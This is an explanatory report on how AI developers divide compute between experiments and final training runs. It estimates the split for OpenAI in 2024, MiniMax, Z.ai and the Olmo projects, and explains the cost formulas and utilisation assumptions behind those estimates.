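# How frontier AI labs divide compute between research experiments and final training runs

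## What a lab's compute is used for

Frontier AI labs, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, are the companies that train the most capable AI models. They train and run these models on specialised chips in large data centres. Compute is the computing power of these chips. OpenAI had access to roughly 1.7 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, according to *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the inputs to AI development. An H100-equivalent is the computing power of one Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip. Analysts use the unit to add up chips of different makes and generations.

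Labs use compute for inference and for R&D. Inference means running a trained model, mostly to answer customers, while R&D means developing models. OpenAI divided its compute about equally between the two in 2025, and used more for R&D than for inference in 2024. Some R&D compute goes to the final training runs that directly produce released models, and the rest is experiment compute.

People who talk about the cost of training a model usually mean only the final run, but a model with a smaller final run can take more compute to develop overall. Epoch AI concluded that the final run for OpenAI's GPT-5 took less compute than the one for its predecessor, GPT-4.5. Developing GPT-5 probably took more compute in total, since OpenAI's yearly spending on R&D compute rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to a projected $9 billion in 2025.

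### From idea to release

The big labs publish little about how they build a model, but the Allen Institute for AI, an American non-profit, publishes nearly everything, so its Olmo 3 family is a useful example of the process. The models are small by frontier standards. The larger of the two sizes has 32 billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training.

Work starts with small trial runs. To test an idea, such as a new way of filtering web pages, a researcher trains one small model with it and another without it, and compares the two. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes trials of models with up to 1 billion parameters, trained on up to 100 billion tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one). Models that small answer many maths and coding questions no better than chance, so the team scored them on the probability they assigned to the correct answer, which shows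 improvement before a model starts getting answers right.

Labs test promising ideas again in larger trials. A de-risking run checks a design before the lab commits to the expensive final run. The Olmo team worked out its recipe on models with 7 billion parameters or fewer, then quickly applied it to the 32-billion-parameter model.

Trial runs serve several purposes. In another open project, the French lab Kyutai gave outside researchers its records of the 3,534 training runs behind the new parts of Moshi, a model that converses in speech. López-Rauhut, Landrieu and colleagues (2026), in *Environmental Footprint of GenAI Research*, found that 71% of the compute went to designing and tuning the model, including directions that Kyutai later dropped. Debugging and failed runs took almost 14%. Another 11% went to safety analyses and ablations, which are runs that remove or change one part of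 a design to see what it contributes. Some of these runs were for writing the scientific paper and preparing the release, so not all experiment compute comes before the final run. Training the final versions took less than 4%.

Before or alongside the trials, a lab may use existing models to write synthetic training data. For Olmo 3, this took about 4.9 million chip-hours on Frontier, a government supercomputer. *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (Morrison, Smith and Strubell, 2026) reports those hours separately because Frontier's AMD chips are slower than H100s.

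Pre-training comes next. The model learns to predict the next token of a huge body of text. The 32-billion-parameter Olmo trained on 5.5 trillion tokens, first for nine and a half days on 512 H100s and then for 35 days on 1,024. Two shorter stages followed, one on selected material and one on long documents. Post-training took about nine more days. It began with example answers and pairs of better and worse answers, and ended with reinforcement learning (RL). In RL, the model makes many attempts (rollouts) at a task, a scoring procedure grades them, and training makes the successful kind more likely. After the first release, the team continued its best RL run for another 21 days on 224 chips and released the result as Olmo 3.1.

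Labs evaluate, or test, models throughout development. They use the results to choose among small trials and, between training stages, to decide which saved version of the model to take forward. In the Moshi logs, tests and checks during training took 10% of the compute. After release, answering customers uses compute for as long as the lab offers the model.

| Step | Counts as |
|---|---|
| Small trial runs, de-risking runs, ablations, failed runs | Experiment compute |
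| Generating synthetic data | Experiment compute |
| Pre-training and post-training of a released model | Final training run |
| Evaluation | Experiment compute |
| Answering customers | External inference |
| Answering the lab's own staff | Internal inference |

*Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) defines the final run as only the pre-training and post-training of the specific model released. Under this definition, a group of similar runs can include both final runs and experiments. For example, the Olmo team ran one post-training stage of its 32-billion-parameter model at four different learning rates (the size of the adjustment at each step). Morrison and colleagues list two of these among the final runs because the released model merges their results, while the other two were experiments.

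### Cases that fit badly

If a lab trains its next flagship model at full scale for months and then shelves it because the result is disappointing, the whole run is experiment compute under these definitions, since it produced no release. The same run would have counted as final if the lab had released the model. A low share for final runs may therefore reflect either one very large shelved run or thousands of small experiments, and outsiders can seldom tell which.

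When several releases share a base model, its training compute can be counted more than once. Denain and Wu count the base once and add only the extra training for each version. Olmo's 32-billion-parameter base took about 1.12 million chip-hours, its reasoning version another 97,000 and its plain chat version 7,000. Counting the base separately for each version would raise the total from 1.22 million chip-hours to 2.35 million.

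Rollouts in reinforcement learning are a form of inference, and Morrison and colleagues describe generating them as functionally identical to serving a model at scale. But the output is used for training and never reaches a customer, so this report classifies rollouts by their purpose. Rollouts for a released model count toward its final training run, and rollouts for a trial count as experiment compute.

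Staff use of coding agents, models that write and run programs on their own, is harder to classify. When researchers use them, this internal inference helps develop models, so it counts as R&D compute. Outsiders who estimate experiment compute by subtracting final runs from R&D compute will therefore include it, even though no experiment has run. Labs may classify it differently. Epoch AI notes that nobody outside OpenAI knows how the company distinguishes "training" from "research" compute. If agents use more and more chips, outsiders' estimates of experiment compute could grow while the number of experiments stays the same.

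Two other uses of compute are classified differently depending on whose rules one follows. The first is generating synthetic data, which the European Union's guidelines on general-purpose AI count towards a model's training compute, according to the news site PPC Land, whereas Denain and Wu place it outside the final run. The second is serving labs' models through cloud companies such as Microsoft and Amazon, which sell access to some of them to their own customers. Anthropic pays for the chips used and books all of the revenue, while OpenAI, before 2026, did not pay for them and booked a fifth of the revenue. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) follows each company's accounting and estimates that this choice affects its compute estimates by around 10–25%.

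### FLOP, chip-hours and money

Compute can be measured in FLOPs, chip-hours or money. A FLOP is one arithmetic operation, so the number of FLOPs is the amount of calculation a job requires. A chip-hour is one chip occupied for one hour, whether it is working or waiting. Cost is the number of chip-hours multiplied by the hourly rental price per chip, which Denain and Wu put at $1.50 to $3.00 for chips of the H100's generation.

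For a language model the FLOP count follows from a rule of thumb: training takes about six operations per parameter per token. Where a model activates only some of its parameters for each token, as many now do, only the active ones count, and the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) applies the rule in that form. Getting from FLOP to money requires one more quantity, utilisation, which is the share of a chip's peak speed that a job achieves. The conversion is then

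cost = FLOP / (peak FLOP per second × utilisation × 3,600) × price per chip-hour

Training a model with 100 billion parameters on 6 trillion tokens of text requires 6 × (10¹¹ parameters) × (6 × 10¹² tokens) = 3.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP. A chip with a peak of 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, running at 40% utilisation, performs 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 3,600 seconds = 1.44 × 10¹⁸ FLOP in an hour, so the job takes 2.5 million chip-hours. At $2 per chip-hour, it costs $5 million. At 20% utilisation, it takes twice as many chip-hours and costs $10 million.

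An H100 can perform about 989 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers and twice as many on 8-bit ones, so combining a utilisation figure measured against one peak with the other peak makes the cost estimate wrong by a factor of two. Utilisation figures also tend to describe a run while it is going well. The 32-billion-parameter Olmo processed 1,960 tokens per second on each chip, at 41% utilisation. At that pace 5.5 trillion tokens should take about 780,000 chip-hours, but Morrison and colleagues recorded 1.05 million. Ettinger and colleagues mention crashes, restarts and other engineering problems that kept the run below full speed, which probably explain the gap.

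Cost estimates depend heavily on which work they include. Ettinger and colleagues put the cost of their 32-billion-parameter reasoning model at $2.75 million, based on 1,024 H100s running for 56 days at $2 per GPU-hour. Morrison and colleagues counted 8.34 million chip-hours for the whole model family, including trials but excluding synthetic data, which would cost almost $17 million at the same rate.

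### Why the split depends on the unit

An idle chip costs as much to rent as a busy one. If experiments run at lower utilisation than final runs, each dollar spent on them buys fewer operations, and they weigh more in money than in FLOP. Let s be the share of money that goes to final runs. At equal chip prices,

share in FLOP = s × final-run utilisation / (s × final-run utilisation + (1 − s) × experiment utilisation)

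A lab that spends $20 million on final runs at 40% utilisation and $80 million on experiments at 20% uses a fifth of its money and a third of its FLOP on final runs. At the same utilisation rates, the roughly 10% of R&D spending that Epoch AI estimated for OpenAI's final runs in 2024 would be about 18% of the FLOP.

There are good reasons to expect such a gap. Denain and Wu point to failed jobs, debugging and waiting between runs. Very small models also use chips inefficiently. *Neurograf v1* (2026) describes five Romanian-language models trained on four H100s, and overhead, rather than arithmetic, limited the training speed of the smallest, which has 160 million parameters. Teams also don't usually spend time tuning small experiments for speed, according to *Instant GPU Efficiency Visibility at Fleet Scale* (2026). It gives the example of a robotics experiment on 256 H100s in which communication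 between chips left their arithmetic units idle for most of every training step.

The size of the gap across a whole lab is much less certain. *SAKURAONE* (2026) gives measurements from a Japanese project that trained medical language models on a cluster of about 800 chips, with eight chips per server. In a typical job on 17 to 32 servers, the chips were active 98% of the time, compared with around 20% in a typical job on one or two servers. "Active" here means doing any work at all, which is a looser measure than the share of peak speed. Jobs on four servers or fewer made up 86% of all jobs but took under 5% of the chip time, so the low activity of the smallest jobs had little effect on the total. For a frontier lab, the utilisation of medium and large experiments matters most, and there is little public evidence on it.

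Final runs can also be inefficient. Pre-training of the Beam model reached 21% utilisation in steady running and 18% with restarts included, about half of what Olmo achieved. Utilisation is lower still in reinforcement learning. Denain and Wu assume 5–20% in their main text and 1–10% in their appendix, and Olmo's figures favour the lower range. *Training Foundation Models with a Single Algorithm* (2026) counts about two operations per parameter for generating a token and six for training on it. By that count, utilisation was a little over 1% for the 18.7 billion tokens in the RL stage of the 32-billion-parameter reasoning model, or somewhat more if the team discarded many rollouts. The split of compute within that stage depends heavily on the unit. Rollouts account for a quarter of the operations by the same count, but they took 71% of the chip-hours, even though the training chips spent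 about three quarters of their time waiting for them. As RL takes up more of the final run, the difference in utilisation between final runs and experiments may well shrink or even reverse.

Chip-hours are the more useful measure of how many experiments a lab can run, since a chip assigned to one job is usually unavailable to others even while it is idle. Someone also has to design each experiment and write its code, and AI tools speed up that work. A researcher who uses them to write several times as many experiments in a week may not have enough chips to run them.

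## How OpenAI's 2024 compute spending was broken down

OpenAI did not publish how much of its 2024 R&D compute spending was left for experiments after final training runs, so Epoch AI estimated it. Epoch's analysts used press reports to put total R&D compute spending at about $5 billion, and estimated that the final runs of the released models cost roughly $500 million of that. This left about $4.5 billion.

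### What OpenAI spent

In September 2024, OpenAI was trying to raise about $7 billion and gave potential investors financial documents. Journalists at the New York Times and The Information, a technology news site, saw them. Isaac and Griffith (2024), in *OpenAI Is Growing Fast and Burning Through Piles of Money*, reported that computing power from Microsoft was the company's biggest cost. They warned that the documents did not clearly explain OpenAI's losses, and that the expected loss left out the shares it gives employees. OpenAI declined to comment.

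The press reports contained three figures for compute in 2024:

| Item | Reported amount | Epoch AI's reading |
|---|---|---|
| Compute to train models | $3 billion | $3 billion of R&D compute |
| Research compute, amortised over "multiple years" | $1 billion | $2 billion of R&D compute |
| Inference | $1.8 billion | $1.8 billion of inference |

Amortising a cost spreads it over several years in the accounts, so $2 billion amortised over two years is recorded as $1 billion in each. Epoch AI guessed that OpenAI had used a two-year schedule and therefore doubled the amortised $1 billion. That gives $5 billion of R&D compute and, with inference, a total of $6.8 billion. OpenAI owned few AI chips in 2024, so these cloud bills cover nearly all the compute it used. They presumably exclude Microsoft's cost of running OpenAI's models in its own products, such as Copilot, but that cost is for inference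 and does not affect the R&D total.

These figures are second-hand. *AI Companies Documentation* (You, Croxton and colleagues, 2025) says that Epoch AI grades credible press reports that rely on insiders as "likely", one step below "confident". Other accounts of the investor documents are consistent with the three figures. TheWrap's *Four Truths About OpenAI’s Wild Financial Position* lists $3 billion for training, $2 billion for inference, $700 million for salaries, $500 million for data and a $700 million payment to Microsoft, against revenue of $4 billion and a loss of $5 billion. The listed costs total $6.9 billion, while revenue plus the loss implies total costs of $9 billion. The remaining $2.1 billion or so is enough to include a $1 billion charge for research compute. But all these accounts rely on the same documents, so their agreement shows only that journalists reported the numbers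 in them accurately.

Better evidence came out in 2026, when someone leaked OpenAI's audited accounts. Zitron published the main figures in *OpenAI Losses Increased Nearly 8X in 2025, With Spending Hitting $34 Billion*, and the Financial Times verified them. Total costs in 2024 were $12.48 billion, which Fortune (2026) also reported. Revenue was $3.7 billion, as the investor documents had projected. R&D cost $7.81 billion, including compute, salaries, data and everything else. Compute of $5 billion would be 64% of that, which is plausible. In 2025, OpenAI's payments to Microsoft alone were 55% of its R&D costs, and the same share in 2024 would be $4.3 billion.

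Electricity provides a rougher check on Epoch AI's total of $6.8 billion, without relying on financial accounts. OpenAI's *A business that scales with the value of intelligence* puts the company's compute at 0.2 gigawatts in 2023 and 0.6 gigawatts in 2024. If an H100 needs about 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the server and cooling, 0.6 gigawatts can power around 430,000 of them. Renting that many for a year at $2 an hour would cost $7.5 billion. If OpenAI only reached 0.6 gigawatts at the end of the year and averaged 0.4, the cost would be $5 billion. Epoch AI's total lies between these two figures, although OpenAI also used older chips, which rent for less.

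### What the released models cost

GPT-4.5 was the most expensive release. Epoch AI had better evidence about which chips were used to train it and for how long than about the number of operations, so it estimated the cost by multiplying the number of chips by the hours they ran and the price per chip-hour. This method needs no assumption about utilisation.

Epoch AI gave each input as a range, with a 10% chance that the true value is lower than the range and a 10% chance that it is higher.

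| Input | Low | High | Geometric midpoint |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100s in the cluster | 40,000 | 100,000 | 63,200 |
| Length of the run in days | 90 | 165 | 122 |
| Price per chip-hour | $1.50 | $3.00 | $2.12 |

The geometric midpoint is the square root of low times high, a sensible middle value when the uncertainty is a matter of "twice as much or half as much". The cost is then

63,200 chips × 122 days × 24 hours ≈ 185 million chip-hours

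185 million chip-hours × $2.12 ≈ $390 million

That is roughly 175 times as many chip-hours as pre-training the 32-billion-parameter Olmo took.

GPT-4.5 would have cost $130 million if all three inputs were at their low values and $1.19 billion if all three were at their high values. Both extremes are unlikely because all three estimates would have to be off in the same direction. If the inputs vary independently and each follows a lognormal distribution (a bell curve on a logarithmic scale), there is an 80% chance that the cost was between about $205 million and $750 million.

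The number of chips is the least certain input. Epoch AI took it from a third-party estimate and from satellite images of a Microsoft data centre in Goodyear, Arizona, where it believes the run took place. Epoch AI's *Microsoft Goodyear* explains how analysts count chips from such images. They identify the cooling equipment, infer how much power the site can use, and divide by the power each chip needs. By July 2026 the site held an estimated 205,000 H100-equivalents, but some of those were newer chips, so the present capacity is a poor guide to 2024. The run may also have used more than one cluster. Amin Tootoonchian, OpenAI's chief system architect, said of the compute for GPT-4.5 that it "was not available as part of one cluster", in remarks reproduced in *GPT 4.5*, a page of notes on the model. This doesn't affect the estimate if he meant several buildings at Goodyear, but if he meant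 several sites, a count of the chips at Goodyear could be too low.

For the other models, Epoch AI estimated the number of operations and converted it into a cost using standard assumptions about utilisation and price. Each cost in the table below is the geometric midpoint of the range, converted with the formula from the previous section, assuming 16-bit arithmetic on H100s, 30% utilisation and $2.12 per chip-hour. The calculation assumes that each range covers its whole row.

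| Models | Range for training compute | Cost at the midpoint |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 10²⁵ to 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP | $44 million |
| GPT-4o mini | 10²⁴ to 10²⁵ FLOP | $6 million |
| Sora Turbo, which generates video | 10²⁴ to 10²⁶ FLOP | $20 million |
| Reasoning models, from o1-preview to the o3 preview | 1–30% of the compute for GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini | $3 million |
| Others, mostly updates of GPT-4o | 1–100% of the compute for GPT-4o | $4 million |

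These add up to just under $80 million. Denain and Wu put final runs at 9.6% of $5 billion, or $480 million, which leaves about $90 million for final runs other than GPT-4.5. A small difference is expected because adding midpoints tends to understate the total when some ranges are as wide as Sora's.

GPT-4.5 therefore accounts for about four fifths of the estimated spending on final runs. A moderate error in the size of one cluster in Arizona would change that total much more than large errors about the reasoning models would.

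### How far the share could move

The following table changes one assumption at a time and leaves the rest as they were.

| Change | R&D compute | Final runs | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $5 billion | $480 million | 9.6% |
| Research compute amortised over one year | $4 billion | $480 million | 12% |
| Amortised over three years | $6 billion | $480 million | 8% |
| Amortised over four years | $7 billion | $480 million | 7% |
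| GPT-4.5 cost $205 million | $5 billion | $295 million | 6% |
| GPT-4.5 cost $750 million | $5 billion | $840 million | 17% |
| All other models at the top of their ranges | $5 billion | $840 million | 17% |

The amortisation period is a guess, but it matters less than one might expect. "Multiple years" presumably means at least two, so one year is a lower bound. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute* (2025) also considers four years, which is closer to how long companies usually take to write off chips.

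Doubling the $1 billion also ignores growth in spending. On a two-year schedule, the 2024 charge would include half of what OpenAI spent on research compute in 2023 and half of what it spent in 2024. If that spending tripled between the two years, as OpenAI's power capacity did, the charge equals two thirds of the 2024 amount (one half plus one sixth). A $1 billion charge then means OpenAI spent $1.5 billion on research compute in 2024 rather than $2 billion, so R&D compute was $4.5 billion and the share 11%. With a four-year schedule and the same growth in earlier years, the 2024 amount is $2.7 billion and the share 8%. Allowing for growth narrows the range, and Epoch AI's figure stays near the middle of it.

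OpenAI may also have spread some of the $3 billion for training over several years. Siegler, in *OpenAI Must Scale a Massive Money Mountain*, notes that the company's forecast of a profit in 2026 seems to rely on such accounting. If so, it spent more in 2024 than the reports imply, and final runs took a smaller share. But even if all $7.81 billion of R&D costs in the audited accounts had been compute, the $480 million for final runs would still be 6% of the total.

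OpenAI evidently budgets for training and research separately. The Decoder's *OpenAI investors face high risks, internal forecasts show* reports that it projected $10 billion for training and $5 billion for research in 2026. The boundary between the two is unknown, but this matters less than it might seem. Epoch AI estimates that the final runs of the released models cost around $480 million, only 16% of the $3 billion for training in 2024. Unless that estimate is far too low, most of the training compute, like the research compute, went to something other than final runs.

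The inference figure looks much less reliable. Zitron, in *Here's How Much OpenAI Spends On Inference*, used other leaked documents to report that OpenAI spent $3.77 billion on inference at Microsoft in 2024, about twice the $1.8 billion that Epoch AI used. An earlier press account, summarised in *AI Leadership Makes for a Difficult Balance Sheet*, also put inference at about $4 billion for the year. Part of the gap may exist because the investor documents had to project the last quarter, which by Zitron's figures accounted for 39% of the year's inference spending, by far the most of any quarter.

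The $3.77 billion figure for inference is hard to reconcile with the audited accounts, in which the entire cost of revenue (what a company spends to deliver its products) was $2.65 billion. If both leaks are accurate, OpenAI must have recorded at least $1.1 billion of inference under another heading, possibly R&D, since researchers also run models to test them and to generate data.

The share of R&D compute spending that went to final training runs depends on where the missing $2 billion belongs. If the investor documents left it out, R&D compute is still $5 billion and the share is still about a tenth, but R&D falls from 74% of all compute spending to 57%. Total spending would then be $8.8 billion, somewhat more than the total implied by the electricity figures. If Epoch AI instead counted $2 billion of customer inference as R&D, the true R&D total was $3 billion and the share was 16%.

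The price of a chip-hour can also distort the result, because Epoch AI compared the cost of final runs at an assumed market price with OpenAI's actual total compute spending, and OpenAI did not pay market prices. *AI Leadership Makes for a Difficult Balance Sheet* gives Microsoft's rate as about $10.30 an hour for a server with eight chips, or $1.29 per chip. At that rate, GPT-4.5 would have cost about $240 million. However, the rate was probably for the older A100, because the public prices quoted beside it are far below what Microsoft listed for H100 servers. The Decoder adds that Microsoft seems to have covered some of the cloud costs with credits that counted towards its investment, which makes the real price even harder to establish.

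Epoch AI has used two quite different cost figures for GPT-4.5, both in *Why GPT-5 used less training compute*. The article takes about $200 million for pre-training as an illustration, while a footnote suggests slightly less than the roughly $500 million it cost to train xAI's Grok 4. Both figures are within or close to the range above, and they would put the share between 6% and 12%.

The exact figure is quite uncertain, but final runs almost certainly took the smaller part. Even if GPT-4.5 and every other model were at the top of their ranges, chips cost $3 an hour, and R&D compute was only $4 billion, final runs would have cost about $1.8 billion, or 46% of the total. It is very unlikely that so many estimates were wrong in the same direction.

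### Which releases count

Epoch AI allowed one quarter between training a model and releasing it, so it matched 2024 spending to models released from the second quarter of 2024 through the first quarter of 2025. Denain and Wu used the same lag when they repeated the analysis for two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai.

The choice of dates makes little difference for most models. GPT-4o came out in May 2024, so OpenAI may have done much of its training in 2023. Leaving it out would lower the share from 9.6% to 8.7%. GPT-4.1 came out in April 2025, just after the period ended. If it cost as much as GPT-4o and OpenAI trained it in 2024, including it would raise the share to 10.5%.

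OpenAI probably trained GPT-4.5 between May and September 2024, so its cost belongs to that year, but it did not release the model until the end of February 2025. If the release had slipped to April, a strict application of the rule would have moved $390 million out of final runs and left them with a share of less than 2%, even though OpenAI would have used its compute in the same way. Because the share depends so much on one large model, an average over several years would be more reliable than a figure for a single year.

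### What the remainder contains

Subtracting the final training runs leaves about $4.5 billion, the part of the estimated spending that could not be assigned to a released model. This report counts it as experiment compute, and people often describe it as money for experiments, but nobody has measured what OpenAI did with it.

The remainder includes small trials and de-risking runs, synthetic data, basic research, models that OpenAI trained but never released, models it released after March 2025, and idle time on rented chips. It may also include custom models for particular customers. Denain and Wu left custom models out of their count of final runs, reasoning that they probably need only a little extra training on top of a public model. Any error in the estimate for final runs also affects the remainder. If GPT-4.5 cost $200 million more than Epoch AI estimated, then $200 million of the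 spending attributed to experiments went to a final run.

So we can't tell from the estimate how much OpenAI spent on exploratory research, meaning work on uncertain ideas that might take years to produce results. The remainder would include compute for hundreds of trials to tune next month's product, for tests of a new kind of model, and for large models that disappointed. One abandoned run as big as GPT-4.5 would account for almost 9% of the $4.5 billion, and five would account for more than 40%. There is no public evidence that OpenAI abandoned five such runs in 2024, but the spending figures would look the same if it had.

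GPT-4.5 itself came fairly close to this category. Epoch AI thinks it was probably an attempt to build GPT-5 that OpenAI then released under a more modest name.

The compute available to OpenAI's researchers for small experiments in 2024 may have been well below $4.5 billion, because large training runs occupy chips whether or not the model is released. At the midpoint of Epoch AI's ranges, a run like GPT-4.5 occupies 63,000 chips for four months, and researchers cannot use those chips for small experiments during that time. Calculating how much compute was available would require OpenAI's records of the size and purpose of each job, like those Kyutai released for Moshi.

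## Whether other developers show the same split

The estimate for OpenAI covers only one year and relies on leaked spending figures. Better figures exist for two smaller Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai (also known as Zhipu), which disclosed their spending on R&D compute when they listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange in January 2026. Both publish most of their models, so outsiders can estimate what the final runs cost. Denain and Wu made such estimates in March 2026 and found that final runs accounted for less than half of R&D compute spending at both companies.

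| Developer | Spending period | Models released | R&D compute | Share for final runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | April 2024 to March 2025 | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| MiniMax | October 2024 to September 2025 | 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% |
| Z.ai | July 2024 to June 2025 | October 2024 to September 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% |

### How Denain and Wu estimated the shares

Denain and Wu followed the method used for OpenAI, including the one-quarter lag between spending and release. They took the FLOP for most of the final runs from Epoch AI's database and converted it into dollars with the usual cost formula. They kept the price range of $1.50 to $3.00 per chip-hour and assumed that pre-training ran at 15–35% utilisation. This is lower than Epoch AI's default because they assumed the companies used H800s, which have the same peak speed as H100s but slower memory and slower connections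 between chips.

Denain and Wu then ran a Monte Carlo simulation to see how uncertain the total was. The program picks a random value for utilisation, for price and for any FLOP count that the developer did not disclose, calculates the total cost, and repeats this 50,000 times. The median result is the estimate, and the spread of results gives the interval around it. In each round, they applied the same utilisation and price to every model, reasoning that both depend mostly on the market and the period. Errors in these two assumptions therefore don't cancel out across models. Even if every FLOP count were exact, the 90% interval would run from about half to twice the estimate.

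DeepSeek, another Chinese developer, has published the chip-hours for one of its models, so the method can be checked against them. DeepSeek-V3 activates 37 billion parameters per token and trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, so pre-training took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. This would take 2.63 million chip-hours at the midpoint of Denain and Wu's utilisation range and the peak speed they use for 8-bit training. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) gives 2.66 million. The close match is partly luck, but it suggests the assumptions are about right for pre-training.

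For reinforcement learning (RL), however, Denain and Wu give two utilisation ranges, with midpoints of 10% in the main text and 3.2% in the appendix. The same RL run therefore costs about three times as much under the appendix's range. The effect on the published shares depends on how much of the final-run cost is RL. For Olmo 3, RL made up 8% of the final chip-hours. If the same was true of MiniMax and Z.ai, and the published shares use the appendix's range, switching to the main text's range would lower MiniMax's share from 22.6% to 21.4%. If they use the main text's range, switching to the appendix's would raise MiniMax's share from 22.6% to 26.4% and Z.ai's from 12.3% to 14.4%. The change would be larger for a company that did much more RL.

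The figures in *EngGPT2* (2026), a report on an open language model that cost about €500,000 to train, also support the lower range, as Olmo's do. The report puts utilisation in post-training "well below 10%" and attributes this to generating text one token at a time, frequent synchronisation between chips, evaluation and small batches.

### What MiniMax and Z.ai spent

The spending totals should be the most reliable part of the study, since they come from the companies' own filings, but MiniMax's seems too low. MiniMax records the cost of training, fine-tuning and experiments as R&D, and the cost of serving customers separately. Its draft prospectus puts cloud spending on training at $140.6 million in 2024. For the first nine months of each year, it gives the same item as a percentage of revenue:

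January to September 2024: 530.0% × $19.5 million ≈ $103 million

January to September 2025: 266.5% × $53.4 million ≈ $142 million

MiniMax therefore spent about $37 million in the last quarter of 2024, and about $180 million over the twelve months that Denain and Wu describe. Their figure of $141 million matches spending in either calendar year 2024 or the first nine months of 2025. At 22.6% of $141 million, the final runs cost about $32 million, which is 18% of $180 million.

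Z.ai's total has a similar problem. In a separate breakdown based on the listing documents, Epoch AI puts Z.ai's R&D compute at $183 million for the first half of 2025 alone. If the twelve-month total was $216 million, Z.ai spent only $33 million in the second half of 2024 and more than five times as much in the next six months. Its overall R&D spending grew much more slowly. It was about 2.2 billion yuan ($305 million) for all of 2024, based on figures in CnTechPost's *Chinese AI star Zhipu sees wider loss on R&D spending* (2026), and roughly 1.5 billion yuan ($214 million) for the first half of 2025, based on figures in The Standard's *China's Zhipu AI revenue quintuples in first half, loss narrows* (2026). If Z.ai spent $100 million on R&D compute in the second half of 2024, the twelve-month total was $283 million and final runs took about 9% of it.

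Z.ai's disclosed figure also covers only the fees the company paid to outside compute suppliers. Denain and Wu note that it owns and leases some equipment as well, whose cost the prospectus doesn't report separately. Including that cost would lower the share further.

### One video model

The cost of MiniMax's final runs depends heavily on Hailuo 02, a video-generation model. MiniMax did not disclose enough to calculate the model's training FLOP, so Denain and Wu estimated its cost at $18 million, with a 90% interval from $5 million to $51 million. They considered this reasonable because Hailuo brought in 32.7% of MiniMax's revenue in 2025, and companies tend to spend more on training commercially important models.

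| Assumption | R&D compute | Final runs | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| As published | $141 million | $32 million | 22.6% |
| All twelve months of spending | $180 million | $32 million | 18% |
| The same, with Hailuo 02 at $5 million | $180 million | $19 million | 11% |
| The same, with Hailuo 02 at $51 million | $180 million | $65 million | 36% |

When Denain and Wu left out the final runs for the Hailuo models, the share of MiniMax's R&D compute that went to final runs fell to about 12%, with a 90% interval from 6.4% to 23.5%. They call this a lower bound because they still counted the Hailuo experiments in the R&D total. If Hailuo used a third of R&D compute, in line with its share of revenue, final runs would make up about 18% of the R&D compute for the remaining models.

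These shares may already be out of date. Caixin Global's *MiniMax's Revenue Jumps 280% as Business Customers Drive Growth* (2026) reports that MiniMax made more revenue in the first half of 2026 than in all of 2025, and that it also spent more on research and computing capacity. Z.ai's R&D spending rose by more than a third over the same period.

### Developers that count chip-hours or energy

In *Holistically Evaluating the Environmental Impact of Creating Language Models*, Morrison, Na and colleagues (2025) used the project's own logs to measure the split directly for earlier OLMo models, the largest of which had 13 billion parameters. They measured the power that the chips drew during 813 development runs and the final runs. Development used 459 megawatt-hours, about a third of the total, and the final runs used 913. Development's share was far smaller than the share Epoch AI estimated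 for experiments at OpenAI.

Part of the difference comes from which models were counted as final. Six of the models in the final group were internal experiments that the Allen Institute never released, and together they used about 84 megawatt-hours. Counting them as experiments raises the experiment share of energy from 33% to 40%. The share is also higher when measured in chip-hours. Development took 680,000 of the project's 1.65 million chip-hours, or 41%, even with those six models still counted as final.

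Development took a much larger share for Olmo 3. In their 2026 paper, Morrison and colleagues found that it used 82.2% of the chip-hours and final runs used 17.8%. They compare this with a development share of about 50% in the earlier paper, but that figure was a percentage of what the final runs used, not of the total, so the increase was larger than they state. Measured in chip-hours or energy, development took about half as much as final runs in the earlier project and 4.6 times as much in the later one.

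| Stage of Olmo 3 | Chip-hours | Share for development |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | 4.07 million | 68.5% |
| Training on selected material and long documents, and tests of data mixtures | 2.48 million | 97.5% |
| Training on example answers | 0.30 million | 92.9% |
| Training on pairs of better and worse answers | 0.07 million | 97.1% |
| Reinforcement learning | 1.41 million | 91.8% |
| Total | 8.34 million | 82.2% |

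Morrison and colleagues attribute the increase to the larger number of training stages, each of which needs its own experiments. This explains only part of the increase, since development would still have taken 79% without the three post-training stages in the table. Most of the extra compute went to pre-training trials and data tests. The data tests and the trials for the two stages after pre-training took 2.4 million chip-hours, more than the earlier project used in total.

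The 82.2% also leaves out the synthetic data generated on Frontier, whose chips drew about a third of the power of an H100. If each chip-hour there counts as a third of an H100-hour, the share for final runs falls from 17.8% to about 15%.

These percentages describe projects that each ended in a release. A company's R&D total also includes basic research and abandoned models, so experiments probably make up a larger share of that total than of its successful projects. But a company can reuse the results of one experiment in many products.

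The share of compute used for final runs can vary widely even within one small project. *Who Needs Labels?* (2026) describes a method for adapting image models to specialised data. The project used about 34,700 chip-hours, 14% of them for final runs. That share was 25% for one set of microscope images, but only 0.3% for photographs from wildlife cameras, because nearly all of the compute for those went to evaluation during development.

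### Published costs that leave experiments out

The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* gives a cost of $5.576 million, based on 2.788 million chip-hours at an assumed price of $2 each. According to the same passage, this excludes earlier research and trial runs on architectures, algorithms and data. The figure therefore gives no information about DeepSeek's experiment share. It also leaves out part of the cost of developing the model, although people often cite it as evidence that a developer can build a strong model for very little money.

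The missing costs could be large. DeepSeek trained V3 on a cluster of 2,048 H800s, which would take about 57 days to supply 2.788 million chip-hours. Renting the cluster for a year at the same price would cost $36 million. If DeepSeek had used it only for R&D that year, and V3 had been the only final run, that run would have taken 16% of the year's compute. The $5.576 million also excludes the training of another DeepSeek model, whose outputs helped teach V3 to reason.

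Ettinger and colleagues cite DeepSeek's figure as an example of how developers usually report costs, but they report elapsed time for Olmo 3 instead. The 56 days they report include some post-training experiments.

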